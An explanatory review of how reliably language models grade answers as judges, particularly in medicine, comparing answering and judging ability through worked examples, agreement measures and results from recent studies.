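# Reliability of Language Models as Judges of Answers in Medicine and Other Specialist Fields

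## Answering a question and judging an answer

A language model can grade answers as well as write them. In "LLM-as-a-judge", a model is given a question and an answer and asked to mark the answer right or wrong, score it out of ten, or list the criteria it meets. The model doing the grading is the judge, and the model or person who wrote the answer is the answerer. Medicine has taken up the practice quickly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, counted 134 healthcare studies that used a model as judge, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, point out that people tend to choose the model with the best exam or leaderboard results as the judge, assuming that a model good at answering must be good at judging.

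Suppose examinees must name the first drug to give, with its dose and route, for an adult who is wheezing and has dangerously low blood pressure minutes after a wasp sting. One writes "epinephrine, 0.5 mg, injected into the muscle of the outer thigh", which is correct. Another writes that histamine drives the reaction, so treatment should start with an intravenous antihistamine, plus a corticosteroid to prevent a second wave of symptoms. This reads well, and histamine does play a part, but neither drug opens a closing airway in time, and the delay can kill. A third writes "half a millilitre of 1:1000 adrenaline into the vastus lateralis", which means the same as the first answer. Adrenaline is the British name for epinephrine, a 1:1000 solution contains one milligram per millilitre, and the vastus lateralis is the large muscle on the outside of the thigh.

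The judge has to pass the epinephrine and adrenaline answers and fail the antihistamine one. Older automatic scores are bad at this. Some count the short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that these scores can penalise a correct answer for its phrasing. The adrenaline answer, for example, shares almost no words with the epinephrine one. Newer scores compare meanings and cope better with paraphrase, but they can miss negations and numbers, such as a tenfold overdose written as 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg.

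### Three jobs called "judging"

The knowledge a judge needs depends on what it receives besides the question and the answer. In reference-free judging it receives nothing else, so it must have learned in training that epinephrine comes first, and enough pharmacology to tell a sensible dose from a dangerous one.

When a judge has a reference answer, it compares the new answer with one that experts accept as correct and decides whether the two are equivalent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize how this differs from reference-free judging in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A reference-free judge must decide whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers, which nobody can write out in full for most questions. A judge with a reference must decide only whether the response is equivalent to one known member of that set.

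For the wasp sting, a judge with a reference does not need to know how to treat a severe allergic reaction, but it still needs some medical knowledge. If it cannot connect "vastus lateralis" with "outer thigh", it may mark a correct answer wrong however good the reference is. A single reference also misleads when a question has several distinct right answers, and Chandak and colleagues kept their human-graded tests to questions with only one. Occasionally a reference makes judging harder. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, looking for the loop is much easier than establishing that the answer and the reference are the same network. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

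The remaining job is judging against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the judge receives the clinical context, the response and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short reason. How much medical knowledge the judge needs depends on how the physician worded the criterion. "Names epinephrine as the first drug" gives the judge most of the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes an example with a less specific criterion. A patient's blood pressure still averages 145/95 on an ACE inhibitor, a common first drug for high blood pressure, and the response suggests adding 12.5 mg of hydrochlorothiazide. The criterion requires a standard second-line drug class and a correct starting dose in line with guidelines, but it does not state the dose, so the judge has to assess the dose without a reference.

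### Why models do the grading

For years test-makers avoided having to judge answers by using multiple choice, which a computer can mark by comparing letters. But picking an answer from a list is a different task from producing one. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks, first with the answer options and then without them. The strongest models beat the human-expert baseline on two of the benchmarks when they had the options, and did much worse without them. When given only the four options, the strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that some of the benchmark was in their training data.

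*ROUNDS* (2026) found the same drop in accuracy without answer options across all seven models and all five datasets. On one set of skin-disease cases, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%, and one small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 79.0% to 25.0%. Missing knowledge may not explain all of such a drop, because some exam questions make little sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues filtered two general benchmarks for questions that stand on their own and have one right answer, they removed more than half of the material. But the options do reveal a lot about the answer. Chandak and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on a ten-option benchmark where guessing gives 10%.

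Researchers therefore moved to open answers, which someone has to read and grade. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical benchmarks have shifted from question-and-answer pairs to physicians grading free text, which is slow and expensive, so studies use small panels that often come from one institution or specialty. In one project reviewed in *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians took 1,618 hours to check 13,290 statements from accounts of patients' hospital stays, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement. In another, physicians took around ten minutes to grade a summary of a patient's records, while a model took 22 seconds. In law, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of automatic grading for legal answers, marking is so slow that students get little feedback before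 the exam that counts.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

In pointwise grading, a judge gives a single answer a verdict or a score. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers to the same question.

*SCAN* (2025), which proposes a more efficient evaluation method, acknowledges that pairwise grading is usually more reliable than pointwise grading, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models tested. Ten models need ten pointwise grades per question, or forty-five pairwise comparisons. *SoK* cites a legal study in which attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality. A language model judge that compared the answers in pairs matched the attorneys' ranking better than rubric scores did.

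Pairwise comparison also has weaknesses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker answers irrelevant features that judges tend to like. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for pointwise scores. Forcing a judge to choose can also create an apparent difference between answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, too small to distinguish from zero. The same judges still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, and on many of the near-ties the winner changed when the researchers repeated the question.

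A more basic objection in medicine is that a pairwise judge can prefer the antihistamine answer to something even worse and count it as a win. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is safe to act on needs a pointwise verdict. Lin and colleagues chose pointwise grading for a related reason. They wanted to measure the difference between answering and judging, and choosing the better of two answers blurs that difference because it is itself a small multiple-choice test.

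### Two expectations

The case for choosing the best answerer as judge is that both jobs draw on the same knowledge. A teacher who cannot do the sum cannot mark it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this into a small mathematical model of the reference-free judge. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and passes the other answer only if the two match. A correct answer therefore passes with probability c. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the very same mistake. If the question has k possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, that happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, is then

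½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With four options and a judge that solves 70% of the questions, the formula gives a judging accuracy of 0.80. If the judge solves only 25% (c = 0.25), the rate of blind guessing, its accuracy falls to 0.50, no better than chance. In free text, the number of possible answers (k) has no practical limit and two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the formula approaches (1 + c)/2, or 0.85 for the 70% judge. Chen and colleagues treat these values as ceilings. Models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, so a judge that would have chosen the antihistamine itself will accept it as an answer.

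They also limit the claim to questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They accept that judging is easier than solving when there is an easy check, such as whether the units are correct. The rival expectation is that checking differs from answering in general, not only when such a check exists, and that it is sometimes easier and has errors of its own.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that "Is Paris the capital of France?" is easier for a model to answer than "What is the capital of France?" To find out how this gap arises, they trained eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts that no model could have seen before, including a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to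 produce the fact collapsed, while their ability to confirm it declined more slowly. These results suggest that a judge could recognise the right treatment without being able to name it. After retraining on a changed fact, the models produced only the new answer, but when checking answers they still accepted the old one as well. Treatment guidelines change regularly, and a judge with this fault would accept a drug that physicians have since abandoned.

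Results from advanced mathematics give some support to the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions step by step. On nearly all problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had solved correctly. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a model that approved every step without reading it would score the same on both.

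In school mathematics, by contrast, models have marked solutions poorly even when they could probably solve the problems. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 exam solutions by high-school students, at a level where leading models solve nearly every problem. The models had the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's mark on 37.9% of solutions and was off by two points or more on 26.3%. A second human marker, who regraded 50 of the solutions, matched the first on 82% and was never off by two points or more. Inability to solve the problems is an unlikely explanation for the models' errors, because the same models marked machine-written solutions to the same problems more accurately. Studies that directly compare answering and judging have also produced conflicting results.

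### The 2024 paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the early statement of the second expectation, though its results are now dated. In December 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 each answered 905 trivia questions, then judged the others' answers and those of a weaker model without a reference answer. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, but only 80% of its verdicts were right. GPT-3.5 had a larger gap, with 79% of its answers and 62% of its verdicts correct. PaLM-2 judged slightly better than it answered, with 66% of its answers and 70% of its verdicts correct.

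Oh and colleagues illustrate their paradox with two cases. In the first, GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then, as judge, marks that same answer wrong. It did not pass about 7.7% of its own correct answers. In the second, GPT-4 answers a question wrongly but accepts another model's correct answer, as it did for 35 of 45 such answers. Oh and colleagues call this second case unfaithful grading, since the verdict cannot rest on what the judge would have answered. Experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that GPT-4 recognised answers it could not recall. Leniency could also explain the figure, because all 45 answers were correct.

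On questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, it passed 118 of the 578 wrong answers it judged (false acceptances) and failed 356 of the 1,658 correct ones (false rejections). The models are long obsolete and the questions were trivia rather than medical, so these figures are weak evidence about a judge that someone might choose today. They do show that a model can answer a question correctly and still pass wrong answers to it and fail correct ones.

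### Measuring agreement

Researchers assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. For example, physicians might pass 85 of 100 answers and fail the other 15. (Clinicians disagree among themselves, but this example treats their verdict as settled.) One judge passes all 100 answers without reading them. Another passes 80 of the 85 correct answers and 5 of the 15 wrong ones.

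| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge that reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Precision | 85% | 94% |
| Recall | 100% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.61 |

Percent agreement is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the physicians'. Precision is the share of the answers passed by the judge that the physicians also passed. Recall is the share of the answers passed by the physicians that the judge also passed. A judge that passes every answer has perfect recall, because recall ignores the answers the physicians failed.

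Kappa corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each passes an answer, from their observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible gain over chance. The careless judge passes 100% of answers and the physicians pass 85%, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85. Observed agreement is also 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0, which means the judge agrees with the physicians no more than chance would predict. The careful judge's observed agreement is only five percentage points higher, at 0.90, but its chance agreement is 0.745 and its kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

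Real studies show the same gap. Li and colleagues cite one in which a judge of medical dialogues and discharge summaries agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59. The gap is wider in the 2024 trivia experiment. Oh and colleagues report that PaLM-2 had the best F1 score (an average of precision and recall) on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves, at 0.88 against 0.85 for GPT-4. But PaLM-2 accepted 262 of the 313 wrong answers it judged on those questions. Kappa calculated from the same counts is 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.08 for PaLM-2.

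## Measuring the two abilities separately

Agreement with experts measures how well a model judges, but not whether it could have answered the questions itself. The exam scores people use to choose a judge measure answering, but usually on different questions. A fair comparison tests the same model in both roles on the same questions, and Lin and colleagues found a simple way to do this. The models they tested, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, but the design works with any model.

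### Three facts about each answer

The judge begins by answering every question itself, with no other answer in view. A different model, the answerer, then answers the same questions. Next, the judge receives each question with the answerer's answer, but without the answer key, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Comparing all of this with the key gives three yes-or-no variables for each item, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

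- G: the judge's own answer was right.
- J: the judge's verdict was right.
- A: the answer it graded was right.

Suppose a judge recommends an antihistamine for the wasp sting but marks the answerer's recommendation of epinephrine as correct. Then G = 0, J = 1 and A = 1. If the answerer had also recommended an antihistamine and the judge had marked that as correct, all three would be 0.

Lin and colleagues ran eleven judges and three weaker answerers on 21 sets of 100 questions, which included college-level exams, school mathematics and creative writing, so each judge gave 6,300 verdicts. They instructed each judge to solve the question step by step before comparing its result with the answer it was grading. The judge therefore solved each question twice, and the two attempts could differ. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers to hard problems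 that judges had wrongly marked as incorrect. In 39.1% of these cases, the judge had made a mistake in its own working while grading.

G records only the first attempt, which may understate how well a judge does when it can see a candidate answer. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku answered 54% of a set of graduate science questions correctly, but graded other answers as accurately as their formula predicts for a judge that solves 69%. They suggest that a weaker judge may benefit more from seeing a candidate answer, though differences in difficulty between the questions may have inflated the 69% figure.

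The design requires pointwise grading because A has to describe one answer, and a pairwise comparison has two. Lin and colleagues also wanted to avoid the selection biases that appear when a judge chooses between answers, such as preferring whichever comes first.

Answering accuracy is the number of questions with G = 1 divided by the number of questions. For judging, Lin and colleagues use F1, which combines precision and recall:

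F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Writing n(…) for the number of items that fit a description, the same quantity is

F1 = 2 × n(J = 1, A = 1) / [2 × n(J = 1, A = 1) + n(J = 0)].

A weakness of F1 is that it leaves out wrong answers that the judge correctly failed. The formula counts only the right answers that the judge passed and the judge's wrong verdicts. On a set made up entirely of wrong answers, F1 is therefore zero or undefined, however good the judge is.

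### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the answerer gets 70 right. The table shows how many correct verdicts the judge gives on the 70 right answers and on the 30 wrong ones.

| Answers graded | Judge answered the question correctly itself | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (70) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Wrong answers (30) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
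| All answers (100) | 65 of 75 (87%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The bottom row alone suggests that knowing the answer matters a great deal. The judge's verdicts are right 87% of the time on questions it can answer and 48% of the time on the others. The correlation between G and J is 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two always go together.

But a judge that passed every answer without reading it would produce nearly the same result. Its verdicts would be correct whenever the answer was right, which is 60 times out of 75 (80%) on the questions it could answer itself and 10 times out of 25 (40%) on the rest. The correlation between G and J would be 0.38. This happens because the judge and the answerer tend to succeed on the same questions, presumably the easier ones, and a lenient judge does well on right answers.

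The trivia experiment by Oh and colleagues shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on whose answers it grades. Although GPT-4's own knowledge of trivia was the same each time, its verdicts were right for 88% of GPT-3.5's answers and 87% of PaLM-2's, but for only 64% of those from Vicuna-13b, a weak open model that got 46% of the questions right.

Lin and colleagues deal with this by calculating a partial correlation, which measures the relationship between G and J after removing the part that A can account for:

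r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √{[1 − r(G,A)²] × [1 − r(J,A)²]}

Each r on the right side of the formula is an ordinary correlation between two of the variables. In the example, r(G,A) is 0.38 because the judge and answerer succeed on similar questions, and r(J,A) is 0.63 because the judge does much better on correct answers. The numerator is 0.40 − 0.38 × 0.63, or about 0.16, and the denominator is about 0.72. The partial correlation is 0.22, a little over half the raw correlation of 0.40.

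The partial correlation cannot show whether answering and judging are related when a judge answers every question correctly, because G never varies. Lin and colleagues list a value of 0 for Mistral Medium 3 on a set of mathematics problems that it solved perfectly, but that zero is not evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

### Right and wrong answers apart

The first two rows of the table show that being able to answer the question makes little difference to the judge's accuracy on right answers but a large difference on wrong ones. On right answers, the judge's verdict is correct 95% of the time when it can answer the question and 90% when it cannot. On wrong answers, the rates are 53% and 20%. The correlation between G and J is 0.08 among the right answers and 0.35 among the wrong ones. The partial correlation of 0.22 is a blend of the two, so it does not mean that the effect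 is small everywhere.

The table also shows that the judge accepts almost half of the wrong answers to questions it can answer itself. Someone using the judge to screen medical advice would want to know this first, but neither correlation shows it. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately, and split each group by whether the judge could answer the question.

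The usual overall scores do not solve the problem. The judge in the example has an F1 of 0.85, while a judge that passes everything has an F1 of 0.82. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to F1 because it ignores correctly rejected answers and because it changes with the share of right answers in the test. They make the second objection to plain accuracy and kappa as well. The invented judge shows how large the effect can be. If it grades an answerer that is right 93% of the time instead of 70%, and passes right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the scores change as follows:

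| Measure | Answerer right 70% of the time | Answerer right 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | 77% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that a judge passes and the share of wrong answers that it fails. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing a judge. They simulated 100,000 cases in which someone picks one of three judges and uses it to rank five models. Balanced accuracy identified the best judge for the ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

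They prefer a single number because two rates can favor different judges. That is reasonable for choosing a judge, but less helpful for finding out how knowledge affects judging. In the worked example, balanced accuracy is 0.74 on questions the judge can answer and 0.55 on those it can't. This is a fairer comparison than 87% with 48%, but it doesn't show that most of the difference comes from wrong answers.

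Readers also need the two rates to interpret the judge's grades. In the example, the judge passes 85 answers out of 100 when only 70 are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge's raw pass rate tends to overstate the accuracy of weak answerers and understate that of strong ones. The paper estimates the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers from separate human-labelled samples.

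Wrong answers may need to be divided further by type of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on answers with different kinds of planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in general capability, came last at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. The judges were only ten points apart on a sample of 50 such answers, so their exact order means little. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also come last on omissions in an earlier set written by a different model. In medicine, an omission can matter as much as a false statement. For example, every sentence of advice on a wasp sting could be accurate, yet the advice could fail to mention epinephrine.

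### Across models, across questions and across training

"Does answering ability go with judging ability?" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often used to support another.

Researchers can compare models to see whether those that answer better also judge better. Each model gets two scores, one for answering accuracy and one for judging. Someone choosing between judges needs this comparison. But even if better answerers do judge better, that does not show that judges use their knowledge of a field when they grade. A newer model may read more closely, calculate more reliably and follow instructions better, which would raise both scores.

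One can also ask whether a single model judges better on the questions it can answer. G, J and A measure this, and it matters to someone deciding which of a judge's verdicts to send to a physician for checking. The results for a single model need not match those across models. Lin and colleagues found a clear positive trend across models but mostly weak partial correlations across questions.

A partial correlation across questions can still be too high, because holding A fixed does not hold difficulty fixed. When a question is hard, the judge is less likely to answer it correctly, and the mistake in a wrong answer may also be harder to spot. Chen and colleagues note that a judge could also appear to tell right answers from wrong ones by giving low scores whenever a question looks hard, without reading the answer. They correct for this by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same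 question. On a set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet had a 0.86 chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one across all questions, and a 0.74 chance within the same question.

This correction measures judging better, but it cannot show whether knowledge helps, because a single judge either answered a given question correctly or did not. To test this with difficulty held fixed, researchers would need several judges to grade the same answers. They could then check whether judges that answered a question correctly graded the answers to it better than judges that did not.

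The remaining question is whether training that makes a model better at answering questions in a field also makes it a better judge of answers. A hospital considering paying for a domain-adapted model as a judge needs to know this. Comparing existing models cannot settle it, because they differ in many other ways. The direct test is to measure both abilities in the same model before and after training.

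Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, measured the two abilities separately in mathematics with three small models. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another to decide whether its own solutions were correct. They then had every version judge solutions written by a different model. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

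| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judging, worsened the middle one's and improved the largest one's. Training to check solutions improved the judging of all three. It also produced about the same answering accuracy as training to solve, and the two versions of each model scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other on average across six benchmarks. In this experiment, then, training to judge helped answering more reliably than training to answer helped judging. The same pattern may not hold in medicine, because these were small models trained on mathematics, and further training in medicine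 often aims to add facts rather than improve reasoning.

### Faults in the design

Several common choices can spoil any of these comparisons, most directly putting a reference answer in the judge's prompt. The judge may then give correct verdicts on questions it could never have answered. *Judging Against the Reference* found that most judges were more than 90% accurate when they had the true reference. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored 96.0% on a set of science questions. The researchers then swapped each reference for an unrelated answer of the same type and counted a response as correct if it matched the new reference. Llama's accuracy fell to 36.2%, which would not have happened if it had only been matching text. A score obtained with a reference therefore mixes matching with knowledge in unknown proportions, and it cannot be used to measure how well a model judges without a reference.

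When few answers are wrong, a judge can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of computer-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

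Even the worked example has too few wrong answers for a firm conclusion. It compares 8 right verdicts out of 15 with 3 out of 15. If knowledge made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight. An answerer that is right 93% of the time would leave only seven wrong answers to divide between the two groups.

Zhou and colleagues got around the shortage by collecting 64 answers to each question from every model, then giving the judges four right and four wrong answers wherever there were enough of each. Wrong answers are easier to collect from a weak model, but judges also catch them more easily. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often make surface errors, such as contradicting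 themselves, whereas strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Lin and colleagues deliberately used answerers weaker than their judges, so their judges may have caught more errors than they would have in answers from equally strong models.

A third fault is to compare a multiple-choice score with the grading of open answers. A model that matched the averages on the skin-disease cases in *ROUNDS* would score 79.7% with answer options and 44.3% without. If it gave correct verdicts on 65% of open answers, it would seem worse at judging than at answering when compared with the first score, but better when compared with the second. A judge that knows nothing would also guess a quarter of four-option questions correctly on average, which would put questions it cannot answer in the G = 1 group.

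*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) warns that when multiple-choice questions are converted to open form, the original key may no longer be the only right answer. A judge then needs extensive medical knowledge even when it has the key. Keeping the multiple-choice format can also cause problems. In an early version of their experiment, Chen, Wei and colleagues gave the judge only the letter of the chosen option, without its text. The judge therefore had no answer to assess, and the results wrongly suggested that it could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

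Questions that the judge saw in training inflate its answering accuracy, and a memorised answer may be less useful for spotting someone else's mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues tried to measure this inflation by testing Claude Sonnet on two sets of hard science questions. It correctly answered 62.6% of the questions in a widely used benchmark and 54.7% in a newer set on the same subjects, which it was less likely to have seen. Other differences between the two sets may explain some of the gap.

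Excluding unfinished answers caused a larger error. Sonnet sometimes reached its output limit before giving an answer, and leaving those questions out raised its score on the first set from 62.6% to 84.0%. Models tend to run out of space on questions they cannot solve, so the exclusion removes mostly failures. Someone who used the higher figure would greatly overestimate how much the judge knew.

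Finally, the grades that decide whether an answer is right often come from a single expert. *ECG-LLM* (2025), which presents a model for questions about heart recordings, had one expert check a sample of a judge's verdicts. The two agreed on 80% of them. The expert accepted every answer the judge had passed, but also nearly half of those it had failed. With only one expert, there is no way to tell whether the judge was too strict or the expert too generous. A mistaken grade also causes two errors in the G, J, A design, because changing A from right to wrong changes J as well.

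Small panels of human evaluators are common in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and another 21 had between one and four. In the Polish exam study, six medical experts each graded 200 answers, including 15 control items.

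## Does answering well predict judging well?

Across models of very different strength, better answerers are usually better judges. Among models of similar strength, answering ability predicts judging ability much less well, and a judge that can answer a question correctly may still accept many wrong answers to it. The medical evidence fits this pattern, but it comes from a few models that were given a reference answer when grading.

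### Evidence that better answerers judge better

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest correlations between answering accuracy and judging accuracy. They tested eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and short programming tasks, then compared its own answers with those of seven other models. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer counted, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. Across the eleven models, the correlation was 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 in general knowledge and 0.899 in programming.

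Some of this correlation comes from the design, because every pair contained the judge's own answer. Suppose a judge always prefers its own answer, without reading either one. If it answers 80% of questions correctly, the other model answers 50% correctly, and their successes are independent, then the judge's answer is the correct one in 80% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. Its judging accuracy is therefore 80%. A judge that answers 40% of questions correctly and always prefers its own answer would score 40%.

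The strongest model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, usually preferred its own answer even when it was wrong and the other model's was right. It did so 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. It still scored well overall because its own answer was usually the right one. Favouring its own answers is therefore reasonable for a strong model, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would judge two answers written by others.

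*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem for most judges, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in all 350 pairs. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Four models answered the questions and judged the pairs. Each cell gives the share of questions the model answered correctly, then the share of pairs it judged correctly.

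| Model | All questions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% / 57% | 63% / 70% | 67% / 50% |
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

Across all questions, models that scored higher at answering also tended to score higher at judging, though four models are too few to support a firm conclusion. The two scores matched less well within individual subjects. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it and judged programs worse than they wrote them. The judging score was also strict, because a judge had to pick the right answer with the pair shown in both orders. A judge guessing at random each time would succeed on only a quarter of the pairs.

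A second set of pairs suggests that a model may judge less accurately on questions it cannot reliably answer. The pairs always come from questions that the model writing the answers gets right only inconsistently. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers instead of GPT-4o, Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64% to 45%, putting it behind GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell only from 57% to 54%.

*JudgeBench* also tests reward models, which are language models further trained to score answers and cannot answer questions themselves. One built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer in 62% of pairs, compared with 41% for the original Llama model and 57% for GPT-4o. Part of that gain is an artefact of scoring each answer separately, which means that changing the order of the answers cannot change the verdict and that guessing would get 50%. Even so, a small model with the right training judged about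 as well as models that are much better at answering questions.

Letting a judge reason for longer helps too, but less so when the question depends on knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 69% of the reasoning pairs correctly at its low effort setting and 90% at its high one. On pairs from college-level exams, its accuracy rose only from 63% to 68%. Longer reasoning may not make up for missing knowledge, such as which drug to give first in an emergency.

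### When the judge cannot solve the problem

The link between answering well and judging well should be clearest when the judge has no reference answer and little idea of the correct one. *Competence, Not Accuracy* tests this case. Claude Haiku wrote the answers, and a separate program repeatedly rewrote Haiku's instructions to improve its results. Claude Sonnet scored the answers, but its scores did not affect which instructions the program kept.

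Sonnet solved 27% of five-option questions in research mathematics, where guessing would give 20%. As a judge, it had a 0.49 chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one to the same question, no better than a coin flip. On factual questions, it solved 57%, and its chance of scoring the right answer higher was 0.74.

The researchers then repeated the test with four judges from other developers. Each cell shows the share of questions the judge answered correctly, followed by its chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one.

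| Judge | Graduate science | Factual questions | Research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 37% / 0.48 | 35% / 0.75 | 14% / 0.45 |
| Qwen-7B | 26% / 0.55 | 33% / 0.77 | 21% / 0.32 |
| MiMo-7B | 42% / 0.47 | 42% / 0.67 | 11% / 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 73% / 0.76 | 80% / 0.80 | 8% / 0.31 |

The bottom row is the most useful because it compares one model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, across subjects. The model judged well in the two subjects it knew and worse than chance in mathematics, where it solved only 8% of the problems. General skill at reading and following instructions cannot explain that difference. But the subjects differ in other ways, and the model ran out of space on 75% of the mathematics problems, so the 8% may understate what it could do.

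Among the three small models, the more questions a model solved, the worse it judged, in every column of the table. The gaps are small and are hardly evidence that knowledge harms judging, but the table does not support choosing between similar models by their exam scores. The two Claude models show the same pattern. Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet (63% against 57%) but judged them worse, with a score of 0.63 against 0.74. On graduate science, Haiku solved fewer and judged better. Haiku had written the answers, so it may have approved its own mistakes on the factual questions.

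MiMo-7B solved 42% of the four-option science questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but still judged at chance. The paper therefore treats above-chance answering as necessary for good judging but not sufficient. The evidence for even this weaker claim is imperfect. Qwen-7B solved a third of the factual questions, which by the paper's formula caps its judging score at about 0.67, yet it scored 0.77. This is probably because the table compares right and wrong answers across different questions, which inflated scores on factual questions by 0.12 to 0.19 in the main experiment with Claude.

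A small follow-up used judges to accept or reject each new set of instructions. On factual questions, a judge that had reliably told right answers from wrong ones never accepted a change that made results worse, although it rejected many good ones. A judge that had failed the same test accepted 33% of harmful changes. However, the system controlled by the better judge scored lowest, at 0.825, compared with 0.842 under the worse judge and 0.875 when changes were accepted at random. With three runs per condition, these differences are mostly noise.

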